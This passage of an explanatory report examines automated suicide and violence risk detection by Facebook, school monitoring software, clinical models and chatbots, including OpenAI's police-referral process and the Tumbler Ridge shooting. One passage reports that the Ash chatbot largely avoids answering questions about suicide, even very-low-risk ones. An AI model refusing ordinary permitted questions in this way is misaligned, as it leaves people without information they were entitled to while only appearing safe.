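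Facebook first tried lists of alarming words, but people also use those words to complain about homework. Facebook (2018) describes the replacement, a system that engineers trained on posts users had reported and on reviewers' decisions about those posts. It scores each post using its text, the time of day and the comments underneath. A friend's "Are you OK?" raises the score, and a comment such as "Tell me where you are" suggests more urgent danger. Posts with high scores go to a reviewer, who can show the user sources of support or, in serious cases, escalate.

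Because the training data consisted of reviewers' decisions, the software learned to predict those decisions, not who would attempt suicide.

Facebook's suicide-risk system led the company to contact emergency responders about 100 times in its first month and 3,500 times in a year, or about ten times a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Mark Zuckerberg described these as 3,500 people "who needed help", but the company published no figures to support that. The programme still runs, and Meta's *Suicide prevention* page credits it with saving lives but doesn't give the number of police visits or false alarms.

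The New York Times obtained four police reports about such visits. In one case, according to Advisory Board (2019), police made a woman go to a hospital for an evaluation after Facebook flagged her post, although she told them she had no suicidal thoughts. She may or may not have been telling the truth. The case shows that a flagged post can lead to a compulsory evaluation, but four reports are too few to establish a false alarm rate. Police in Mumbai, where a Facebook alert reportedly brought officers to a young man's home, can also authorise involuntary psychiatric intervention, according to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*.

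### School monitoring software

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) found 14 companies selling such services. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock, and ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six described a second review by humans.

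In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework, according to public records cited in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted a photography class's pictures as suspected nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office.

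That leaves roughly two false alarms for every alert that officials took seriously, a much better ratio than in the violence example. But the officials were judging whether an alert deserved attention, and their figures cover nudity as well as threats. A much smaller share of the alerts must have been about students who would otherwise have hurt themselves or someone else.

Two false alarms for each true one would do little harm if each led only to a quiet talk with a counsellor. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her complexion made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on a school chat, and Gaggle flagged it. Police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as "a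 teachable moment". But state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which in effect set the threshold for calling them close to zero.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye quotes a civil rights lawyer who says many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. Nobody has reported how many of the 72 would have harmed themselves if they had stayed home.

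Another response to an alarm is a phone call. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* describes a trial of a treatment app for people with body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. Participants' answers to weekly surveys triggered 12 risk alerts from 11 people. A clinician phoned after each alert and, in all but one case, reached the person within hours. The clinicians made or reviewed a safety plan with everyone they reached and judged them all to be at low risk. If those judgments were right, the alerts were false alarms about imminent danger, but each led only to a conversation that may have been useful anyway.

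### What police visits and admissions do

There is little evidence on how often a police visit prompted by an alert goes badly. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law review article, warns of needless confinement, violent confrontations with police, and interventions that increase the risk of suicide. These dangers are plausible, but a company choosing a threshold would need to know how often they occur.

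The benefit of an involuntary admission is also uncertain. *Psychiatry in the Digital Age* cites a suicide rate of 484 per 100,000 people a year after discharge from psychiatric hospitals. In the first three months, the annual rate is 1,132 per 100,000, about 80 times that of the general population. Much of the danger remains when patients leave, so a company can't assume that getting someone into hospital has saved them. These rates don't show that admission makes people suicidal, because hospitals admit people who are already at high risk.

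H can't include everything that is wrong with a false alarm. Roychowdhury and Adshead compare a violence assessment with an exercise test for heart disease. A doctor asks for consent before the exercise test and can't detain a competent patient who fails it. A person rated as dangerous may lose their liberty without having agreed to be assessed. They argue that losing liberty is a harm, but losing it because of a flawed assessment is also an injustice. A company that adds up harms and benefits over a million users can easily overlook this injustice because it affects few of them.

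### Costs to people the system never flags

Scanning also affects users the software doesn't flag. Students at Lawrence High School told the Washington Post that they stop to consider their words when writing presentations or emails to teachers, and ask each other "Will this get Gaggled?", according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database. Students who are this careful may also avoid telling a teacher that they feel suicidal.

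Even without software, many patients hide suicidal thoughts because of stigma, as *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* notes, or because they fear being sent to hospital. The prospect of a police visit probably makes some people more guarded, but we don't know how many.

Deterring users from mentioning suicidal intent could matter more than the false alarms. If a tenth of the 1,500 users who express it each week stopped because they had heard about police visits, the detector would raise 135 fewer true flags a week. Those 135 people would no longer see the helpline message and would lose whatever they had gained from talking about their intent, but a count of false alarms would not include them.

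Net benefit can allow for harms of this kind. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people you would be willing to test, with a perfect test, to find one true case, and then subtracting one true alarm for each group of that size. In the violence example, the net benefit after review was about 1.6 per million users. Someone who would accept the loss of privacy for at most 200,000 people to find one dangerous user has to subtract five per million, which makes the net benefit negative. Scanning is worthwhile only to someone who would accept that loss for more than about 600,000 people per case. Even a perfect detector would find only one dangerous user per 100,000 people scanned.

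### Alerts that people ignore

Too many alarms can also overwhelm reviewers. The Lawrence Journal-World reported in 2023 that Gaggle produced nearly 190 alerts within a few weeks of its introduction in Lawrence, many of them outside school hours. It also reported that the superintendent admitted the rollout had been rough. Facebook said it kept false positives low because each one delays help for somebody else. In the example with a million users, the suicide detector raises about 11,300 flags a week. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the work requires about 24 full-time staff.

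In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested how the form of an alert affects whether clinicians act on it. At three neurology clinics in Tennessee, a model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. The estimate was 2% or more in 596 of 7,732 visits. In about half of these, chosen at random, the clinician got a pop-up that interrupted their work. In the rest, the note "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient's summary panel.

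| | Pop-up | Note in panel |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

Clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits a year earlier, so the note in the panel had no noticeable effect. Even an accurate flag has no benefit if staff overlook it. But the pop-up, too, led to a documented assessment in fewer than a quarter of visits, and Walsh and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions cause alert fatigue. If a company interrupts its reviewers for every flag, the pop-ups will probably stop working as well.

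Nobody in either group of the trial had a recorded suicide attempt, or even a recorded episode of suicidal thoughts, in the 30 days after a visit. The model's average forecast was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Better care can't explain the difference, because clinicians assessed almost nobody in the group with the passive note. The hospital's records may have missed some attempts. But if they are roughly complete, the true risk was probably below about 0.5%, and the model's 2% threshold corresponded to an actual risk below 2%, even though the same research group had earlier recalibrated the model.

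### How accurate suicide prediction has to be

The accuracy needed to justify cheap, voluntary help is surprisingly low. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) simulated American primary care doctors offering help to patients with high predicted risk. Anyone flagged would have a short extra appointment costing $76, then either follow-up contact, such as a few phone calls, at $96 a year, or cognitive behavioural therapy at $1,088. Trials suggested that follow-up prevents 17% of suicide attempts and therapy 53%.

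The team called a programme cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. By that standard, the minimum PPVs were:

| Help offered | PPV for suicide attempt | PPV for suicide death |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up contact | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

At a PPV of 0.8%, about eight of every 1,000 flagged patients would attempt suicide within a year, and the calls would prevent one or two of those attempts. The other 992 patients would get an appointment and phone calls they didn't need. Ross and colleagues note that doctors already treat patients at similarly low risk of other conditions. American guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

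Several existing models reach these levels, including the one by Simon and colleagues, which has a PPV of over 5% for attempts. OxMIS also looks worthwhile by this kind of analysis. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites a finding that using OxMIS in England, with extra care for patients above a 1% risk, could save money and slightly improve health.

In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) conclude from the many false alarms in Pokorny's high-risk group that risk assessment can't be a practical basis for prevention. They recommend giving all patients an adequate standard of care instead. The false alarm rate alone doesn't support their conclusion, because about 0.7% of the high-risk group died by suicide each year, ten times the level at which follow-up calls would be worthwhile. But the yearly rate in the low-risk group was almost 0.2%, which is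 also well above that level. If Ross's figures apply to psychiatric patients, Nielssen and colleagues are right that everyone should get the same basic help, including the calls.

The estimate of benefit is the weakest part of the analysis. Most of the trials behind the 17% and 53% involved people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. When Ross's team published, nobody had shown that the same help works for people whom a model picks out before they ask for any. If it were half as effective, the required PPVs would double. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a trial, now under way in three large health systems, of care guided by a risk model. Under usual care in those systems, an assessment may end when a patient denies suicidal thoughts, so the model might help with patients who conceal them.

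The analysis also assumes that a false alarm wastes only money and an hour of a patient's time. It doesn't account for police involvement, forced admission or stigma, so a company can't use its thresholds to justify a response that involves any of these.

### When a missed death outweighs many false alarms

Supporters of frequent alerts argue that a death is so much worse than an unnecessary check that a system should rarely withhold an alert. Advisory Board quotes a Facebook spokesperson as saying that the company had "decided to err on the side of providing people who need help with resources". In Lawrence, a school board member defended Gaggle as a trade-off "for the greater good", and officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

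The threshold rule supports them when the response is mild. Showing a helpline number, for example, is justified even at a PPV below 1%. The rule can support them for violence too. Before review, the detector in the example raised 111 false flags for every true one, so visiting every flagged user does more good than harm if the benefit of visiting one true positive exceeds the harm of visiting 111 people flagged in error. Many people would accept that ratio if a visit prevented a quarter of attacks that would each kill several people, and usually amounted to a polite conversation at the door.

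A company can also review the flags before deciding whom to visit. This loses about two true alarms and removes 950 false ones. Skipping the review is better only if catching one more true alarm justifies more than about 530 false ones, or if the delay would be fatal.

The argument also depends on evidence that acting on alerts prevents deaths. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself. A student who survives after an alert may well have survived without one, since most people with suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. O'Daffer and Bloss found very little research on whether school monitoring works.

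A police visit can also cause a death. Suppose, using invented figures, that visits prevent one in five of the suicides that would otherwise happen in the next few days, and that one visit in 5,000 causes a death. Visits then prevent more deaths than they cause only if the risk of suicide in those few days is above (1/5,000) / (1/5), or 0.1%. In the calculations by Spittal and colleagues, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 in the general population meant a 0.1% risk over a year, so the risk over a few days would be far too low to justify a visit. The risk is far above 0.1% for a user who writes that they have just taken an overdose.

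## What AI systems detect in conversations, and whether the actuarial evidence covers them

A message from someone who says they have just taken an overdose is easy to recognize. Most worrying messages are vaguer, and sometimes the danger is apparent only across several messages. Suppose a user named Dana tells a chatbot on Monday that her family would be better off without her. On Thursday she opens a new conversation and asks how to write a simple will and how to find a home for an elderly dog.

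### From single messages to safety summaries

The first layer of detection is usually a classifier, a small model that scores text and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes one that scans conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, as they happen. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, the user sees a banner with ways to reach a helpline.

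Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, uses two models. The first is fast and tuned to miss as little as possible. It works from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for messages with similar meanings, so it doesn't depend on particular words. A slower language model then checks each flag and discards those that look false. Together they would probably flag what Dana wrote on Monday but not her questions on Thursday, because most people who write wills or rehome dogs aren't suicidal.

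The second layer is the chatbot's language model, which receives the whole conversation as input. If Dana had asked about the dog straight after Monday's remark, the model could have connected the two. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe an Ash user who had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, but the conversational model interpreted it correctly and gave them crisis resources.

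Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SuiChat-CN*, measured how much context helps language models, using excerpts from Chinese group chats about suicide. In one excerpt, somebody uses the words "die" and "suicide" about losing a game. In another, somebody writes "salt" to mean drugs and "leave" to mean die. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV and is 100 for a perfect model. GPT-5 scored 72 with the whole excerpt and 69 with only the suspicious message. Seed-OSS fell from 77 to 71, and one small model did no worse without the context. These differences are modest, although Wang and colleagues call context essential. Context may matter more in an ordinary chatbot, since even an isolated message is suspicious in a group about suicide.

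If Monday's remark and Thursday's questions are in separate conversations, neither layer can connect them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a third layer that can, called safety summaries. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If it had a note about Monday's remark, it might answer Dana's questions and also ask how she is.

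In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, they improved by 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before the change. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies in conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, so they can't show how many real users at risk it recognizes or how many others it wrongly treats as at risk.

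Summaries can also carry a mistake into later conversations. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations. If Dana's remark on Monday was a line from her novel and the note left that out, her questions on Thursday would look more alarming than they should.

### How many users show signs of risk

The estimate used earlier, that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, dates from October 2025. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is a broader category, and that 0.07% of users show signs of possible psychosis or mania.

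To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of risk, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used data from real conversations. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially. It says it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it does not report its system's sensitivity or specificity.

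Those missing numbers matter a great deal because the cases are so rare. Suppose the software flagged 0.15% of users and caught 90% of the real cases. If it also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other users, the true rate would be about 0.16%. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the true rate would be about 0.06%, and most flagged users would be false positives. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but doesn't say so.

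OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This doesn't measure how well they would agree on a user's risk. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If clinicians rated half of the replies undesirable, two of them guessing at random would agree half the time, and 71% to 77% would be only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

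In a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, 9% of ChatGPT's replies fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) misreported this as ChatGPT failing to direct people to help 9% of the time. The failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At the 2025 rate, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, but the users and the software have changed since then. Anthropic reports test scores for Claude but no estimate of how many users are at risk.

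### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues had psychologists read real conversations with Ash. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The researchers randomly drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

A separate language model, the judge, checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged and Ash's classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreement. In September, one flag in four checks was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. That produced more false alarms than they could review, so in December the team required three flags.

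| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but user got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier had therefore missed 80 real cases, but in 77 of them the conversational model had given the user crisis resources. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the very end. Another promised to contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline number. The third said her urge to cut herself had passed after talking to Ash, which hadn't mentioned any crisis resources.

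The second layer helped. The judge and the classifier agreed on 456 conversations, and even if all of those were real cases, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or 15%.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of them, so Ash could not have missed any there. Without those 264, the rate is three in 536, or 0.56%. That is still low, although psychologists didn't review the 456 conversations that both systems had flagged.

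#### What the random sample can show

These figures leave out any conversation that the judge missed. To look for such cases, the team had clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing which ones the judge had flagged. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all of them. The judge had flagged those six and five others, for a specificity of 99.2% and a PPV of 55%.

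Finding no failures in 600 doesn't mean that there are none. If a share q of all conversations were failures, the chance of drawing 600 without a single one would be (1 − q)^600. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.5%, so the team reports 0.5% as the upper limit. (The shortcut is to divide 3 by the size of the sample.)

An upper limit of 0.5% is high when only 1% of conversations involved any risk. If failures made up 0.5% of all conversations, Ash would be failing in half of those that involved risk.

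A system that missed one risky conversation in five would still get all six cases right about a quarter of the time, and even one that missed 39% would do so 5% of the time. To show that Ash misses fewer than 5%, the team would need it to catch about 60 risky conversations without missing one. If 1% of conversations are risky, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many.

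Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that there were between three and about 5.5 failures across the 20,000 conversations. They get the higher number by dividing the three known failures by 54%, the lowest plausible sensitivity for the judge. This assumes that the judge detects Ash's failures as well as it detects other cases. But both are language models, and a hint too indirect for Ash may also be too indirect for the judge, in which case there could be many more failures.

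The audit is still better evidence than a test on invented messages, because real users wrote these conversations and clinicians checked a random sample. But it covers only one mental health app, and people who share their data may differ from other users. It also counts Ash as successful when Ash gives crisis resources, whatever the user does next.

### Tests with simulated users

Most other tests use invented users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* validates VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots treat people at risk of suicide, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. The researchers had language models play users with ten different profiles in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected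 its limits as an AI. A language model then rated the conversations on the same criteria.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the language model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. A majority of three is steadier than any one rater, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the model judges better than a clinician. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the guide together, which probably raised their agreement.

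The study supports using software to grade chatbots' replies. It doesn't show how often a chatbot recognizes a real person at risk. Its users were simulated, and the clinicians gave them mixed ratings for realism.

AI systems tend to do worse in longer tests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk but in only 86% of longer conversations. A system can also reply cautiously without having detected a risk. When Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash, it gave a direct answer 11% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for three GPT-5 models. When clinicians had rated the question very low risk, Ash answered directly only 5% of the time. It seems to avoid the subject in general, which would look safe in a test made up only of dangerous questions.

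In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which can notify a linked parent in "limited high-risk situations". The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Afterward, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no parent got an alert. Parents got alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

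Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the count in its title. The ratio of alerts to prompts, 0.4%, isn't the system's detection rate, because one alert might cover many prompts from the same account, and some prompts may not have called for an alert. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the testers hadn't waited. The institute replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

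If the alerts depend on an account's history, parents may get fewer false alarms, but the system would miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. A test with personas in crisis can't show how many false alarms there would be among other teenagers.

### The argument from the older research

None of these tests compares a flag with what the user later did. Someone might argue that companies can do without such a comparison, because the research on experts and formulas has already settled the matter:

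1. Formulas match or beat unaided judgment when both have the same facts.
2. An AI flag is a formula.
3. Chatbot users, and the outcomes that matter to a company, resemble those in the studies.
4. So AI flags should replace human judgment.

The first step is a sound generalization from Grove's meta-analysis, though there is less evidence for suicide than for violence. But researchers had tested every formula in those studies against known outcomes, since that was how they compared it with the clinicians. The results are therefore not evidence of how well an untested formula would perform.

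#### Is an AI flag a formula?

Grove's team counted a computer program as mechanical, even if it imitated an expert, as long as it always gave the same answer to the same facts. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold meets that definition, but a language model often doesn't. In the September half of the Ash audit, the judge read each conversation four times with the same instructions. It flagged 576 conversations at least once, but 318 of those were flagged in only one or two readings.

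Requiring three flags out of four, as the team did in December, makes the result steadier in clear cases. A conversation that the judge flags in 90% of readings will get at least three flags about 95% of the time. But a conversation that it flags in half of readings will get at least three only 31% of the time, and two rounds of four readings will give different results 43% of the time. A company could instead freeze the model and remove the randomness from its output, which would give it a formula in Grove's sense, at least until the next update.

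A frozen model can still give the same wrong answer every time. Wang and colleagues had 17 language models sort 11,189 group-chat excerpts into six levels of suicide risk. The models' agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while human annotators trained on shared guidelines reached at least 0.84. The models couldn't all be right, even if each were perfectly reproducible. The researchers dropped the 36% of excerpts on which the models didn't agree enough, but a company screening its users has to handle those conversations too.

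Goldberg's equations, which usually did better than the clinicians they copied, are the best support for the second step. A classifier trained on psychologists' labels might similarly classify messages slightly better than the psychologists do. But if psychologists can't predict from a conversation who will attempt suicide, a program that imitates them won't be able to either, because copying doesn't add knowledge that the experts lack.

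A language model that is simply asked whether Dana is at risk is more like Martin's psychiatrist than the clerk who adds up his points, because no rule governs any of Skeem and Monahan's four steps, from choosing the risk factors to producing the estimate. The model may give the dog decisive weight in one conversation and none in the next.

A company could build something much closer to an actuarial instrument. The language model would rate a fixed list of facts, such as a stated plan or a past attempt, and an equation fitted to later outcomes would combine the ratings. Thomas and colleagues did the rating step with the German crisis service's conversations. Fitting the equation requires outcome data that companies don't have.

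#### Are chatbot users like the people in the studies?

Researchers who studied parolees and psychiatric patients knew their subjects' identities, had files on them and could find out what happened to them later. A chatbot company may have little more than the text of the conversation, and may not even know whether the user is a child. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, testers using accounts registered as adult told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but over many days it never switched the accounts to the teen version.

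Fiction widens this difference. A parolee's file records real convictions, but Dana may be writing a novel or playing a character. Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fiction about suicide, which makes sense for a helpline banner because people sometimes describe their own feelings through a character. But the same flag is a weak predictor of what the user will do, because it doesn't distinguish novelists from people in danger.

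People may tell a chatbot things that no clinician hears. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death. She hadn't told her therapist, her parents or her best friend, so any assessment based on what she told her therapist would have missed those thoughts. Her case fits with Nock's study, in which patients' answers on a tablet predicted suicide attempts better than clinicians did. Conversations can also show how a person's state changes from day to day.

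The third step could therefore be wrong in a way that favours AI systems, because conversations might predict suicide better than the hospital records and scales that researchers have tested. One death can't establish this, because it doesn't show how many people write similar things and survive. The advantage would also come from the information, whoever used it. A therapist who had read Rottenberg's conversations would have known about her suicidal thoughts too, so her case isn't evidence that a formula would have judged them better.

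The outcomes differ as well. The older studies counted arrests, assaults, suicide attempts and deaths. The Ash audit counted conversations that expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and VERA-MH graded replies. Neither covered violence towards others. OpenAI's tests did include harm to others, but they measured how ChatGPT responded, so they are not evidence that a flag can predict an attack.

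#### Would flags replace human judgment?

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the first three steps were true. In the older studies, a clinician had judged every case, so a formula could take the clinician's place. Nobody reads most chatbot conversations. Spending five minutes a week on each of a million users would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers. At this first stage, the alternative to an AI flag is a cruder filter or none, so a flag can be useful even if it is no better than a psychologist's judgment.

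People decide whether a flagged conversation is serious, but software could take over that decision too if it did better with the same conversations. In the random sample from Ash, the judge flagged 11 conversations and clinicians confirmed six, rejecting nearly half of the flags as false. But this comparison was bound to favour the clinicians, because their own reading determined which flags counted as correct. A fair test needs independent evidence, such as the user's answer to a direct question about suicidal thoughts or a later hospital record.

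Clinicians usually failed to beat a formula even when they had extra information, and assessors who adjusted violence scores made them less accurate. But those scores had been checked against outcomes. If nobody has done that for an AI flag, the studies give no reason to expect that a reviewer who overrules it will make things worse.

The case for letting software decide alone is much stronger when the response is mild and the software only has to detect whether a message expresses suicidal thoughts, which clinicians can check by reading it. Ash already shows its crisis banner without human review, and Dana can ignore the banner if she was only working on her novel.

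## From a flag to action: human review, trusted contacts and police

Only the user sees a crisis banner. If Dana had instead written that she was going to hurt her brother, the company would also have to decide whether to warn someone else. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company makes that decision for ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's four steps

OpenAI first uses software to screen what users write and do. The software includes classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. Blocklists and classifiers with fixed weights are mechanical methods, while using a reasoning model without fixed rules about which details matter is closer to clinical judgment. OpenAI doesn't report comparing any of these flags with later violence, so there is no reason to assume they are as accurate as a tested actuarial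 instrument.

Trained staff then read what the software flagged, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case on. Because they may have more context than the software had, they can catch some of its mistakes. They have to judge whether the user broke OpenAI's rules, which a second reader can check against the text, and also whether the user may carry out an act of violence, which is a forecast. If they make that forecast by weighing the conversation in their heads, they are using clinical judgment, and psychiatrists who had met their patients predicted violence only moderately well that way.

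When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the overall level of risk using "structured criteria". This may be structured professional judgment, but OpenAI doesn't say what the criteria are. It would be structured professional judgment if every investigator rated the same list of factors and then chose a risk level, as with the HCR-20. If the ratings added up to a level automatically, it would be a mechanical score, and if the criteria were only headings for a written summary, it would be clinical judgment. OpenAI may worry that publishing the criteria would show people what to avoid typing, but it could still report how often two investigators reach the same risk level for the same case.

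Finally, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". "Credible" refers to probability and "imminent" to timing, but neither has a numerical threshold, so two investigators could agree that a user has a 5% chance of attacking someone this month and still disagree about whether to call the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

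The criteria are also flexible and don't require a user to have mentioned all three of a target, a means and a time. A rule that required all three would be easy to apply consistently, but it would miss anyone who kept one of them to themselves. Dropping the requirement catches more of these people but leaves more to judgment. OpenAI has published no test of either version of its criteria, so outsiders can't tell which predicts violence better.

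Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI doesn't describe any way to contest a police referral, or say whether the user would learn about one.

### Why OpenAI treats self-harm differently

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its April 2026 account mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. For users at risk of suicide, it describes giving them local crisis resources, encouraging them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. The policy for adults therefore still seems to have been in force, although OpenAI didn't repeat the earlier statement.

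Teenagers may be an exception. According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI said it might notify the police if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and couldn't reach a parent.

Other companies respond differently. Facebook's reviewers can ask emergency services to check on a suicidal user. Anthropic shows a helpline banner, and Ash gives crisis resources within the conversation. Gaggle sends its alerts to school officials, who may then involve the police.

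For most suicidal users, the evidence favours OpenAI's approach, because few will make an attempt in the next few days and a police visit can do harm. But someone who writes that they have just taken an overdose is at a risk far above any plausible threshold, and an ambulance could save them. Advising them to call one only works if they are willing and able to. Privacy seems a weak reason not to send one if it doesn't prevent a referral when the threat is to somebody else. A better reason for caution is that the company may not know where the user is.

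Separate rules for self-harm and violence also fit badly when one person is at risk of both.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

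OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account almost eight months earlier, in June 2025. Its monitoring software had flagged chats describing gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). The company did not contact the police until after the attack.

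Sixteen days after the attack, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

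British Columbia gives a different account in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. If this is true, more flexible criteria won't fix the problem, because the reviewers had reached the right conclusion and people further from the evidence rejected it.

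The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Seven families who sued in April allege that there were no safeguards for her to evade and that she followed OpenAI's own instructions for opening a new account, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). The week before they sued, Altman had apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

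O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that under the revised criteria it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. If the new criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary didn't mention any review of those accounts.

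#### What the chats may have contained

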